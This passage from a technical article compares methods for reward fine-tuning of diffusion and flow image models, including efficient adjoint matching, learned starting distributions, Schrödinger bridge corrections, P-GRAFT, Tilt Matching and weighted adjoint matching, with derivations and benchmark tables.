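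The forward simulation can go too. At the optimum, a memoryless process produces pairs $(X_t,X_1)$ that one can also obtain by noising a finished sample directly. An iteration therefore has these steps:

1. Generate $X_1$ from the current model with ten steps of the ODE.
2. Draw a time t and new noise $\varepsilon$, and form $X_t = tX_1+(1-t)\varepsilon$.
3. Calculate the gradient of the corrected reward and rescale it.
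4. Regress the network's velocity at $X_t$ onto the resulting target.

An ODE sample depends completely on its starting noise, but this is harmless here because the loss never uses that noise and the KL penalty does not apply to the ODE trajectory.

### Why the optimum is the same

The paper proves that, with exact scores, the original and modified control problems have the same optimal process, including the distribution of whole trajectories. In both problems, the optimal process generates final samples from the tilted distribution and keeps the base process's distribution of noisy states given $X_1$. The two base processes share this conditional distribution, so the optimal processes have the same marginals $p_t^*$ and the same drift.

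The optimal controls differ because the original one is a correction to the pretrained model, while the new one is a correction to the Gaussian process. Training still begins with the pretrained network, which corresponds to a large initial control in the new problem.

The same optimum does not mean the same path towards it. Writing out the velocity target shows the difference:

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)t-1}{N_t}\,X_t+\frac{1-t}{N_t}\Big[X_1+\gamma\,s(X_1,1)+\gamma\,\nabla r(X_1)\Big].$$

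As $\gamma$ approaches zero with the reward held fixed, this target becomes $X_1-\varepsilon$, the ordinary flow-matching target for the model's own samples. A model trained on its own samples reproduces itself, so only the terms with $\gamma$ make it depend on the base distribution and the reward.

The main experiments use $C = 0.51$, which gives $\gamma = 0.02$. For unit-Gaussian data and a linear reward, with exact scores and an exact regression in every round, each round at this setting closes only about 5% of the remaining distance to the target mean. Setting $C = 1$, which gives $\gamma = 1$, would close all of it in one round, as ordinary adjoint matching does in that example. On Stable Diffusion, however, $C = 1$ made training unstable and gave a PickScore of 21.97, compared with 23.16 for $C = 0.51$ and 22.53 for $C = 0.501$.

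### What remains approximate

Adding noise to a finished sample gives the right pairs $(X_t,X_1)$ only at the optimum. Earlier in training, the current process would produce somewhat different pairs, and convergence is not guaranteed.

The base score at t = 1 is harder to compute accurately. Computing it from the network's velocity requires dividing by $1-t$, which greatly magnifies any velocity error near t = 1. The published method replaces $s(X_1,1)$ with $s(X_t,t)$, the score at the noisy state $X_t$ that it has already formed. The paper acknowledges that this introduces bias when t is far from 1.

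The bias is present even without a reward. For samples from the base model, the average of $s(X_1,1)$ given $X_t$ is $t\,s(X_t,t)$, so the substitute is too large by a factor of $1/t$. As a result, the regression adds

$$\frac{\gamma(1-t)^2}{N_t}\,s(X_t,t)$$

to the base velocity, which pushes samples towards regions of high density. One round has a small effect, but the next round trains on the altered samples. In the unit-Gaussian example with $\gamma=0.02$ and no reward, the variance would eventually settle at about 0.5 instead of 1. The published runs last only one epoch, so they may be far from any such limit. Multiplying the substitute by t would remove the error in the case without a reward, though not in general.

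The implementation also multiplies the reward term by $(1-t)^{0.9}/t^{1.5}$ and weights the loss by the inverse of this factor. In theory, the loss weights don't change the best control, but scaling the reward term by a factor that varies with time generally does. The proof that the optimum is identical therefore applies to the ideal method, but not exactly to the one used in the experiments.

More faithful estimates of the score did worse in practice. Evaluating the score on a slightly noised copy of $X_1$ gave a PickScore of 21.78, and differentiating an approximate log-likelihood gave 21.54. Both often produced visibly corrupted images. Removing the correction entirely lowered the PickScore on the image model SANA 1.0 from 23.30 to 21.68, because the training target was then a tilted Gaussian. Random errors of up to 10% in the estimated score made almost no difference, but that test did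 not include systematic errors such as the factor of $1/t$.

### How much faster is it, and are the images as good?

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* measured the two phases that the method changes.

| Phase | Adjoint matching | Efficient version |
|---|---|---|
| Generating samples, time | 16.7 s | 4.5 s |
| Computing the adjoint, time | 34.7 s | 0.4 s |
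| Generating samples, peak memory | 27.4 GB | 27.2 GB |
| Computing the adjoint, peak memory | 73.6 GB | 1.6 GB |

The backward passes through the network use a large amount of memory, while storing the trajectory takes very little, as the third row shows. Together the two phases become about ten times faster, but the complete run is only four times faster because both methods still compute the reward gradient and update the network.

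The next table compares the methods with PickScore as the reward. The efficient version kept the same settings for all three models.

| Model and method | GPU-hours | PickScore | CLIPScore | ImageReward | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, base | – | 20.34 | 0.226 | −0.58 | 0.214 | 5.29 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, adjoint matching | 64 | 23.00 | 0.259 | 0.97 | 0.292 | 6.25 |
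| SD 3.5 Medium, efficient version | 16 | 23.16 | 0.252 | 0.95 | 0.297 | 6.27 |
| SANA 1.0, adjoint matching | 36 | 23.24 | 0.265 | 1.03 | 0.300 | 6.02 |
| SANA 1.0, efficient version | 9 | 23.30 | 0.266 | 1.04 | 0.302 | 6.15 |
| SANA 1.5, adjoint matching | 120 | 23.36 | 0.273 | 1.08 | 0.300 | 6.14 |
| SANA 1.5, efficient version | 30 | 23.43 | 0.267 | 1.05 | 0.305 | 6.25 |

The efficient version scores nearly the same as adjoint matching with a quarter of the compute. It is slightly ahead on PickScore, HPS v2.1 and the aesthetic score for every model, while adjoint matching has the higher CLIPScore and ImageReward on two of the three. The paper gives no standard errors, so differences this small are weak evidence about which method produces better images.

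The evaluation also favors the efficient version. All test images came from a ten-step ODE solver, which closely matches how that version generates its training samples, whereas adjoint matching trained on 40 noisy steps. The paper gives this match as one reason for its results. The match helps anyone who plans to generate images that way, but it makes the comparison less informative about the two losses.

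Another experiment combined PickScore, HPS v2.1 and the aesthetic score into one reward. The efficient version scored higher on every metric except PickScore, including ImageReward (0.98 versus 0.83) and the aesthetic score (6.56 versus 6.21). But the developers tuned the reward weights separately for each method, so the two runs had different tilted distributions as their targets.

None of these scores measures diversity. The approximate score pushes samples towards high-density regions, which could make them less diverse while leaving the quality scores unchanged or even raising them. A test of diversity at equal reward, like the one Domingo-Enrich and colleagues ran against DRaFT-1, would show whether the faster method reduces diversity.

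## What can be done instead of using a memoryless schedule?

A developer can re-tilt the starting noise, correct the reward for the final sample's dependence on that noise, steer the noiseless ODE directly, or train on finished samples without a penalty on the trajectory. The first two methods reach the tilted distribution in theory, but each needs an additional network. Steering the ODE gives a different distribution, which its developers accept. Methods that train on finished samples avoid initial-value bias, although some aim at a modified target.

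### Learning where to start

With any noise schedule, the optimal control produces the tilted distribution if its runs start from $\nu^*(x_0)\propto p_0(x_0)\exp(-V(x_0,0))$. The difficulty is drawing samples from $\nu^*$. The method of Uehara and colleagues does so in three steps:

1. Run the base model many times and train a network to predict the reward of the finished sample from the starting noise. This prediction stands in for $-V(x_0,0)$.
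2. Train a second generator whose output is the starting noise. Each of its runs begins at one fixed point, and without a control it only adds noise until the distribution is Gaussian. Its reward is the prediction from step 1, with a path-KL penalty.
3. Fine-tune the main model, starting every run from the second generator's output.

To make a sample, the user runs the second generator and then the main model.

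The second generator's training also uses a path-KL penalty, but this does not reintroduce the bias because every run begins at the same point, so the starting point carries no information about the result. Uehara and colleagues considered a simpler option, a Gaussian with a learned mean, but rejected it because $\nu^*$ can have several modes.

Step 1 approximates $V(x_0,0)$ because learning it exactly requires fitting exponentiated rewards, which is numerically unstable when the reward weight is large. Uehara and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the plain reward. The prediction then differs from $-V(x_0,0)$ only by a constant if rewards scatter around their average in the same way for every starting noise. Otherwise, the plain average undervalues noises that occasionally lead to a very high reward. In the example with noises A and B, using the plain average would start 85% of runs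 from A instead of 82%, and 91.6% of images would be good instead of 90%.

Tang bounds the combined effect of errors in the control and in the starting distribution. If the learned drift has a root-mean-square error of at most $\epsilon$ at every time, and the second generator produces $\hat\nu$ instead of $\nu^*$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{samples},\,p^*)\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}\sqrt{\int_0^1\frac{dt}{\sigma(t)^2}}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu^*\,\|\,\hat\nu)}.$$

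TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. (The published formula swaps $\hat\nu$ and $\nu^*$, but the proof gives this order.) At a constant $\sigma=0.2$, the first term is five times as large as at $\sigma=1$, so a low-noise sampler needs a more accurate control for the same guarantee.

The main objection is that this approach moves the work to a second model. In the Gaussian example with a linear reward, the new starting distribution supplies 21% of the intended shift at $\sigma=1$ and 94% at $\sigma=0.2$. At $\sigma=0$ it supplies all of the shift, because the base model turns each initial noise into one image and choosing the right noises is enough without fine-tuning. But the second model must then learn a distribution over noises that is about as complicated as the tilted distribution over images.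 The fine-tuned network also works only with its training schedule and the learned starting distribution, so the user cannot switch freely to the ODE.

Uehara and colleagues tested the method on DNA sequences of length 8, for which they knew both the true binding activity and the learned reward that approximates it. They compared it with other methods, including PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) with a KL penalty.

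| Method | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| Learned start and control | 0.989 | 0.88 |

In a separate task with fluorescent proteins, their method reached a reward of 0.98 with a KL divergence of 32, compared with 0.96 and 95 for PPO. These results favour the complete method but do not isolate the effect of the learned start. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for an aesthetic score, their method learned faster than PPO. If the base sampler was close to DDPM, $\nu^*$ was almost Gaussian anyway.

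Anil and colleagues also learn a starting distribution for flow models, but they use it to correct errors in the pretrained model, with no reward involved. Their method, inverse noise correction, uses the reversibility of the ODE to find starting noises that compensate for those errors. They report better unconditional images with less computation per image, which suggests that learning a starting distribution is practical for images, at least when the change needed is small.

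### Correcting the reward for memory

Another option is to keep the Gaussian start and change the reward. The path-KL optimum multiplies the intended density by the average of $\exp(V(X_0,0))$ given $X_1$. If we knew that factor in advance, we could subtract its logarithm from the reward:

$$\hat r(x)=r(x)-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\exp(\hat V(X_0,0))\,|\,X_1=x\right].$$

Here $\hat V$ is the value function for the corrected reward $\hat r$. Fine-tuning on $\hat r$ gives $p_{\text{base}}\exp(\hat r)$ times the same average. The average cancels, leaving $p_{\text{base}}\exp(r)$. In the example with A and B, the corrected reward for a good image is about ln 37 instead of ln 9. Fine-tuning then produces exactly 90% good images, even though half of all runs still start from each noise.

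The resulting process is a Schrödinger bridge, which is the process with the smallest path KL from a base process among all those with the same starting and final distributions. Since $\hat r$ depends on its own value function, a trainer has to find it by repeated approximation. *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler* (2025) alternates between two regressions. Adjoint matching trains the control for the current corrected reward. Corrector matching then uses the new model's pairs of starting points and finished samples to update the correction.

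The corrector does not estimate the average in the formula directly. *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (2026) writes the final cost as $\log\hat\varphi_1-\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is the target density. In the notation used here, $\hat\varphi_1$ is the base density times the bias factor. Adjoint matching needs only its gradient, which is

$$\nabla\log\hat\varphi_1(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x\log p_{\text{base}}(x\,|\,X_0)\;\middle|\;X_1=x\right],$$

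averaged over the runs of the optimal process that end at x. A second network can learn this average by regression on pairs from the current model.

*Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler* proves that the adjoint matching stage finds the process closest to the current backward process among those with the right starting distribution. It also proves that the corrector matching stage finds the process closest to the current forward process among those with the right final distribution, with no constraint on the start. Alternating between these two problems is a classical algorithm called iterative proportional fitting, which converges to the Schrödinger bridge under standard conditions if every stage is solved exactly.

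The number of correction rounds needed depends on how strongly the final sample depends on the initial noise. In the Gaussian example with a linear reward, if training starts with the uncorrected reward, each exact correction multiplies the remaining error in the mean by $\rho^2$. At $\sigma=1$, the model achieves 79% of the intended shift before any correction, 96% after one and 99% after two. At $\sigma=0.2$, reaching 95% takes 47 corrections.

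Fine-tuning a large model this way is also difficult because the corrector's training target contains $p_{\text{base}}(x|x_0)$, the density of finished samples given their starting noise, which has no known formula when the base drift is a neural network. *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler* uses a base process with no drift, so this density is Gaussian. A trainer could also use a driftless base process by moving the pretrained density into the reward, as *Efficient Adjoint Matching* does, but would then need an accurate score for finished images.

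No published experiment appears to use this correction to fine-tune an image model on a reward. *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler* addresses sampling from a density defined by an energy function. *Bridge Matching Sampler* (2026) extends the approach to arbitrary starting distributions and base processes, again for sampling. The earlier adjoint sampling method is the special case in which every run starts from the same point.

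*Efficient Generative Modeling beyond Memoryless Diffusion via Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) applies the idea to generative modelling and gives a reason to use a base process with memory. If the base process is memoryless, the noise and the sample remain independent at the optimum, so training cannot produce a useful pairing between them. A bridge can keep each noise vector close to the sample generated from it.

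### Steering the ODE and accepting a different distribution

*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* fine-tunes the noiseless sampler directly. It adds the control to the velocity and minimises

$$\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt-r(X_1),\qquad \frac{dX_t}{dt}=v_{\text{base}}(X_t,t)+u(X_t,t),$$

with a weight on the reward in practice. This looks like the earlier control problem at $\sigma=0$, in which fine-tuning has no effect. But there $\sigma$ multiplies the control, whereas here the control changes the velocity directly, at a finite cost.

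With this change, the penalty is no longer a KL divergence, because two different noiseless trajectories from the same start have an infinite KL divergence, however close they are. The paper acknowledges that its method does not produce the tilted distribution exactly. The paper describes that target as too restrictive for fine-tuning, and aims to avoid the very large noise of the memoryless schedule.

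Under this objective, each starting noise still leads to exactly one image. Training moves that image towards a better one nearby, whereas tilting changes how often each image appears. With unit-Gaussian data and a suitable reward weight, a sample x moves to the point y that maximises $r(y)-\tfrac12(y-x)^2$. A linear reward then gives the correct tilted distribution. But with the reward $-x^2/2$, every sample moves halfway to zero, so the variance is 0.25 when it should be 0.5.

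The discrepancy is larger when the data vary more in some directions than in others. The table gives the shift as a percentage of what the tilt requires, for Gaussian data and a linear reward that is equally steep in every direction. In the last column, the control acts only from t = 0.8 onward.

| Standard deviation of the data | Control throughout | Last fifth only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 524% | 232% |
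| 1 | 157% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 3% |

Changing the reward weight multiplies a whole column by the same number, so it cannot correct all directions at once. If fine texture corresponds to the directions with little variation, this training changes texture too much relative to composition, and late control makes the imbalance worse.

### Truncating the adjoint

The paper restricts the control to the last few sampling steps, mainly to save time. It trains the velocity only at those steps and carries the reward gradient back only through them. To support this, it proves for Gaussian data that the control is strongest late in generation if the noise has a larger variance than the data. When the two variances are equal, the same formula gives a peak at t = 0.5, so the example justifies the restriction mainly for directions in which the data vary little.

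The paper also tries penalties that grow as the fourth or sixth power of the control. The best control still points along the carried-back gradient, but its size is proportional to the cube root or fifth root of the gradient's size, which makes the control more even over time.

On SiT-XL/2, an image model conditioned on object classes, the training reward was HPSv2. The noisy and noiseless versions both appear in the results.

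| Method | Adjoint steps | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.183 | −0.658 | – |
| DRaFT-1 | – | 0.296 | 0.266 | 26.7 |
| SDE, squared penalty | 50 (all) | 0.279 | −0.084 | 83.8 |
| ODE, squared penalty | 50 (all) | 0.290 | 0.185 | 83.8 |
| SDE, squared penalty | 10 | 0.319 | 0.491 | 47.6 |
| ODE, squared penalty | 10 | 0.316 | 0.450 | 47.3 |
| ODE, fourth-power penalty | 10 | 0.328 | 0.574 | 47.3 |

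Truncating the adjoint improved both the SDE and ODE versions far more than removing the noise did. With ten adjoint steps, the SDE and ODE scores are nearly equal. The ODE has an advantage only with the full adjoint, which the paper describes as prone to accumulating errors in large models.

The second experiment used 20 sampling steps with FLUX.2-Klein, a text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters. LPIPS measures how much the images for one prompt differ, and coverage measures how much of the base model's distribution remains after fine-tuning.

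| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LPIPS | Coverage | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | 1.074 | 0.505 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 1.556 | 0.401 | 0.080 | 24.7 |
| ReFL-5 | 0.466 | 1.473 | 0.431 | 0.047 | 24.1 |
| ODE, 20 adjoint steps (all) | 0.382 | 1.160 | 0.449 | 0.262 | 345.5 |
| ODE, 3 adjoint steps | 0.422 | 1.505 | 0.454 | 0.306 | 65.3 |
| ODE, 1 adjoint step | 0.413 | 1.470 | 0.448 | 0.376 | 32.2 |
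| ODE, 1 adjoint step, sixth-power penalty | 0.470 | 1.531 | 0.424 | 0.139 | 32.2 |

The fall from 345 to 32 seconds per update comes from truncating the adjoint, because both runs use the ODE.

With one adjoint step, the method is close to DRaFT-1. Both push the last velocity along the reward gradient, but this method also pulls it back towards the base velocity. That pull probably explains much of its higher coverage (0.376, against 0.080 for DRaFT-1), though part of the difference comes from a smaller gain in reward. The sixth-power version reaches about the same HPSv2 as the baselines, and its coverage falls to 0.139. Its recall, another measure of overlap with the base distribution, is 0.012, hardly better than DRaFT-1's 0.010.

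The FLUX.2-Klein tables include no run with a memoryless schedule. They also report closeness to the base distribution, but the error from accepting the bias is distance from the tilted distribution.

### Selecting finished samples

Training on finished samples can avoid path KL and the initial-value bias that comes with it. The simplest method is to filter samples with the rejection sampling described at the start, then train on the kept images with the ordinary flow or diffusion loss. The rejection step needs a maximum reward $r_{\max}$. In the example with A and B, it keeps every good image and one bad image in nine, so 90% of the kept images are good, whichever noise they came from.

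The drawback is the number of rejected images. Tang gives the average number of draws per kept image as $\exp(r_{\max})/Z$ in the present notation. The method does not work if the reward has no upper limit.

Practitioners therefore often keep a fixed fraction of samples, such as the best image out of M. Anil and colleagues show that this selection still maximises expected reward minus endpoint KL, but for a reshaped reward, so it generally produces a different tilted distribution from the one defined by the original reward. If F(r) is the fraction of base samples that score below r, keeping the best of M multiplies the density of each image by $M\,F(r(x))^{M-1}$, and the reshaped reward is $(M-1)\log F(r(x))$ up to a constant. Only the ranking of the images matters, and no image can become more than M times as likely.

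Selection can also protect diversity. For molecules that are either stable or unstable, Anil and colleagues keep only one copy of each stable structure in a batch, so the reshaped reward includes a bonus for rare structures.

### Selecting partly generated samples

Anil and colleagues also propose P-GRAFT, which selects partly generated samples. It finishes generating each sample, scores the result, and assigns that score to the sample's noisy state at an intermediate time t. Training on the selected states teaches the model only the part of generation from pure noise up to t, and the base model does the rest.

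With acceptance probability proportional to $\exp(r(X_1))$, the selected states have density proportional to $p_t(x)\exp(-V(x,t))$. This is the correct intermediate distribution for reaching the tilted one. The base model then continues without any control, however, so the finished samples have density

$$p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\exp(-V(X_t,t))\,|\,X_1=x\right]}{Z}.$$

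P-GRAFT therefore applies only the part of the tilt that can be predicted from the state at time t. In the Gaussian example with a linear reward, it achieves a fraction $\rho_t^2$ of the shift, where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between $X_t$ and $X_1$. With memoryless sampling and a handover at t = 0.5, this fraction is one half. If the base model finishes with the ODE, $X_t$ determines $X_1$ and P-GRAFT gives the full tilt. Memory of earlier states therefore helps P-GRAFT, although it causes the bias in path-KL fine-tuning.

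An early handover is a compromise, because earlier states predict the reward less well but have a distribution that is closer to Gaussian and easier to learn. Anil and colleagues, who justify it this way, measured how well states predict the reward on the molecule generator, where the variance of the reward was 0.134. Knowing the state halfway through the steps reduced the variance only to 0.131, while knowing it after three quarters of the steps reduced it to 0.085. For a weak exponential tilt, a handover would therefore achieve about 2% of the possible gain at the halfway point and about 37% at the three-quarter point. Stronger selection can make up for some of this loss.

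On Stable Diffusion 2, P-GRAFT improved VQAScore, a measure of how well images match their prompts, by 8.81% relative to the base model. Anil and colleagues report that it also beat policy-gradient methods on this measure.

A developer who has samples from the target must still train on them without destabilising the model. In *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models*, Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee (2026) add a penalty on departures from the base velocity and reduce it to zero during training. With penalty weight $\beta$, the best velocity is a weighted average in which the base velocity has weight $\beta/(1+\beta)$, so the model reaches the target only as the penalty disappears. The method needs no reward function, but using it for reward fine-tuning requires another method, such as rejection sampling, to supply the samples.

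### Changing the velocity in small steps

Tilt Matching increases the tilt gradually. Define $p_a(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\exp(a\,r(x))$, so that a = 0 gives the base distribution and a = 1 the tilted one. A flow model for $p_a$ has a velocity $v_a$, which is an average over pairs of noise and data weighted by $\exp(a\,r(X_1))$. Differentiating that weighted average gives

$$\frac{\partial v_a}{\partial a}(x,t)=\mathrm{Cov}_a\left(\tfrac{d}{dt}X_t,\;r(X_1)\,\middle|\,X_t=x\right),$$

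where $X_t$ follows the reference path with $X_1$ drawn from $p_a$. At each state, the velocity turns towards endpoints with above-average rewards. The covariance uses the value of the reward and not its gradient.

*Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, 2025) turns this relation into a regression. For a finite increase in a, the covariance is the first term of the exact update, which also contains higher-order terms. The starting noise in each training pair is drawn independently of the data, so the dependence of the sampler's output on its own starting noise does not bias the regression target. If every update is exact, the final velocity is that of a flow model for the tilted distribution.

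They prove that their objective has lower variance than ordinary flow matching, and they report competitive results on Stable Diffusion without the reward multipliers that other methods use. A multiplier such as 12,500 changes the tilted distribution, so a method that works without one stays closer to the target defined by the original reward.

### Penalising changes in the output distribution

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* derives its extra reward from a penalty R(p) on the distribution of finished samples. One choice for R is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average distances between images. With MMD, an image gains reward if it is close to the base model's images and far from the fine-tuned model's other images for the same prompt.

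The optimum is a tilted distribution for the combined reward,

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\exp\big(r(x)+\lambda\,r_R(x;p^*)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the new penalty. The extra reward $r_R$ depends on $p^*$ itself, so training has to evaluate it at the current model and update it as the model changes. In the example with equal numbers of good and bad images, let the distance be 1 between a good and a bad image and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=1$, the optimum has about 82% good images instead of 90%. The method therefore replaces the original target with a more diverse one.

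The experiments build on Reinforce Adjoint Matching, so the sampler's memory does not affect them. At equal reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the new penalty increased diversity by up to 29% and reduced drift from the base model by up to 12%, compared with KL-penalised baselines. With MMD, the model reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with 9% more diversity and 7% more training time than Reinforce Adjoint Matching. Training was 36 to 41 times faster than with Flow-GRPO, but most of that speedup comes from Reinforce Adjoint Matching, since the new penalty adds a little time.

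### Choosing between the alternatives

The table assumes perfect networks and exact optimisation in the second column.

| Method | Distribution at the optimum | Main cost | Use in image fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned start (Uehara and colleagues) | tilted | a value network and a second generator | Stable Diffusion 1.5, start not tested separately |
| Bridge correction | tilted | a corrector network and repeated rounds | no published run apparent |
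| Deterministic adjoint matching | not tilted in general | bias, in exchange for simple training | SiT-XL/2, FLUX.2-Klein |
| Exact rejection | tilted | many rejected images | impractical for strong rewards |
| Best of M | tilted by a reshaped reward | M images for each one kept | limited strength in one round |
| P-GRAFT | partly tilted, or fully with an ODE finish | two networks in each generation | Stable Diffusion 2 |
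| Tilt Matching | tilted | a series of small updates | Stable Diffusion |
| Distribution-based regularisation | tilted by a combined reward | groups of images for each prompt | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |

The choice of method depends partly on whether the reward is differentiable. The published versions of the learned start, the bridge correction and deterministic adjoint matching all use gradients of the reward or target density. A developer whose reward comes from an object counter or a human rating has no such gradient and has to use selection, Tilt Matching or a policy-gradient method. If the reward is differentiable and the sampler's output depends only weakly on its initial noise, correcting the reward once or twice could be enough, as long as the developer can estimate the corrector accurately.

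## Is the tilted distribution the right target?

The tilted distribution is clearly the right target when the reward is a log probability, because any other distribution would give wrong answers. The case for it is weaker when the reward scores how images look. Exact tilting can change which kinds of image a model makes, even if the developer only wanted to improve the details within each kind.

### The case for exactness

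A known target lets researchers recognise errors. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a method, which needs no reward gradients, on a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a linear reward, where a formula gives the correct tilted distribution. Initial-value bias is also an error only relative to such a target.

Some applications need the correct share of samples in each mode. A chemist who samples a molecule's shapes from an energy function wants to know how often each shape occurs, so a method that kept the shares of the Gaussian base would be useless for this purpose.

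Exact tilting also controls reward strength with a single parameter, $a$. If $p_a(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\exp(a\,r(x))$, each extra point of reward multiplies an image's relative probability by $e^a$, regardless of the sampler. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) controls reward strength with a temperature and calls a value of 1 a natural balance between reward and closeness to the base model. This is true only if the reward has meaningful units. A learned score has none, which is why published weights can be as large as 12,500.

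The tilted distribution also has the smallest KL divergence from the base among all distributions with the same average reward. A method that keeps more diversity at that reward must therefore be further from the base in KL divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum for language-model training. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective the two share often has a concentrated optimum, so optimising it correctly can reduce diversity. A large reward weight turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Equally good answers also keep their original odds relative to each other, so a rare one stays rare relative to a common one.

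*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) shows that even when the tilted distribution is known, sampling from it is computationally intractable in general, including for a reward that is a negative square along one direction. This is a worst-case result, and sampling can be much easier for particular base models.

### Two modes that the reward should treat alike

Beyler and Bach object that exact tilting moves probability between modes for reasons unrelated to what the reward was meant to change. Their example has two equally likely Gaussian modes in the plane, centred at $(-m,0)$ and $(m,0)$, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The reward $-x_2^2/2$ is higher for samples closer to the horizontal axis. Both centres already lie on that axis, so a developer might expect each mode to become narrower vertically and keep its half of the probability.

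The tilt multiplies each mode's share by its average exponentiated reward. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $s_i$, that average is $1/\sqrt{1+a s_i^2}$, so the ratio of the first mode's share to the second's becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+a s_2^2}{1+a s_1^2}}.$$

With $s_1=0.5$, $s_2=1$ and $a=8$, the ratio is $\sqrt{9/3}\approx1.73$. The narrow mode ends up with about 63% of the samples and the wide one with 37%. The distance between the modes does not appear in the formula, so the shift is the same however far apart they are.

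| Reward weight a | Share of narrow mode | Vertical variance, narrow mode | Vertical variance, wide mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 63% | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| no limit | 67% | 0 | 0 |

Very little of the improvement in reward comes from this shift. At $a=8$, average reward rises from −0.3125 to −0.0468, and flattening the two modes without changing their shares would alone raise it to −0.0486. The narrow mode gains probability mainly because it needs less flattening, which adds less KL. The smaller KL accounts for about 80% of the narrow mode's advantage in the objective, and its slightly higher final reward accounts for the rest.

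Keeping the modes' shares equal would also take only slightly more KL divergence to reach the same average reward, 0.450 compared with 0.413 for the exact tilt.

The effect can be much larger in more dimensions. If the reward penalised the squared distance from the axis in ten directions, each with the same pair of standard deviations, the ratio would be $3^5=243$, and the wide mode would almost disappear.

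### Making early changes expensive

Under the memoryless schedule, a trajectory's mode is still undecided early in generation, so a small push can change where it ends up. Beyler and Bach make such pushes expensive by adding a time-dependent weight $w(t)$ to the control cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1\frac{w(t)}{2}\,\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt-a\,r(X_1)\right].$$

Image models settle coarse features, such as the outline of an object, before fine ones. A large weight at early times therefore keeps the coarse features close to the base model's, while a small weight later lets training improve the details. The method, weighted adjoint matching, changes the training loss only by dividing the lean adjoint by $w(t)$, and it takes no more computation than ordinary adjoint matching.

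This weight is equivalent to extra KL penalties on the beginnings of trajectories. Suppose $w$ is $1+w_0$ before a time $t_s$ and 1 afterwards. Training then maximises

$$a\,\mathbb{E}[r(X_1)]-\mathrm{KL}(\text{whole trajectory})-w_0\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{trajectory up to }t_s),$$

with both divergences taken given the starting noise. If $w$ falls gradually, there is a penalty on the trajectory up to every time t, in proportion to how fast $w$ is falling at that time.

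When $w_0$ is very large, the result has a familiar form. Fine-tuning leaves the state at $t_s$ with its base distribution and tilts the finished samples separately for each such state:

$$p(x)=p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{a\,r(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{1}{Z(X_{t_s})}\,\middle|\,X_1=x\right],\qquad Z(y)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{a\,r(X_1)}\,\middle|\,X_{t_s}=y\right].$$

This is the formula for initial-value bias with $X_{t_s}$ in place of the starting noise. Weighted adjoint matching keeps the memoryless schedule, which removes the accidental bias. It then deliberately introduces a similar bias at a time the developer chooses, so it no longer targets the tilted distribution.

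The method also no longer guarantees that the tuned network works with every sampler, because the optimum now depends on the state at $t_s$ as well as the finished sample. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with a linear reward and $t_s=0.5$, memoryless sampling produces 50% of the full tilt's shift, while the ODE produces 29%. Developers who plan to generate with the ODE should therefore choose $a$ and $t_s$ by looking at ODE samples.

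### Results on mixtures and digits

Beyler and Bach first tested a mixture with centres at $(\pm2,0)$ and variances of 0.25 and 0.5. These variances are closer together than in the example above, so even an unlimited reward weight would give the narrow mode a share of only 59%. Adjoint matching followed the predicted curve of reward against mode share, except at high rewards, where its samples were more unbalanced than predicted. With a control weight of 100,000 before $t_s$, the reward rose and the balance stayed the same for $t_s=0.5$, 0.65 and 0.8. At $t_s=0.25$ the modes had not yet separated, and the result was close to that of ordinary adjoint matching.

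A second mixture had four modes, at $(\pm4,\pm2)$, and the reward was $x_1+x_2$. Here the reward itself is higher at the top-right mode than at the other three. At $a=1$ the exact tilt puts 98% of samples in that mode, although it shifts samples within each mode by only 0.25 along each axis.

The formula for $p(x)$ predicts when protection should fail. A state at the centre of one mode's noisy cluster at time $t_s$ becomes more likely to switch to the opposite mode than to stay once $a$ exceeds $m\,t_s^2/(1-t_s)^2$, where $m$ is half the distance between the modes. The table compares this limit with the results for reward weights up to 9.2.

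| $t_s$ | Limit on a, left to right | Limit on a, bottom to top | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | collapse, but at a higher a than adjoint matching |
| 0.6 | 9 | 4.5 | collapse between bottom and top only |
| 0.7 | 22 | 11 | all four modes kept |
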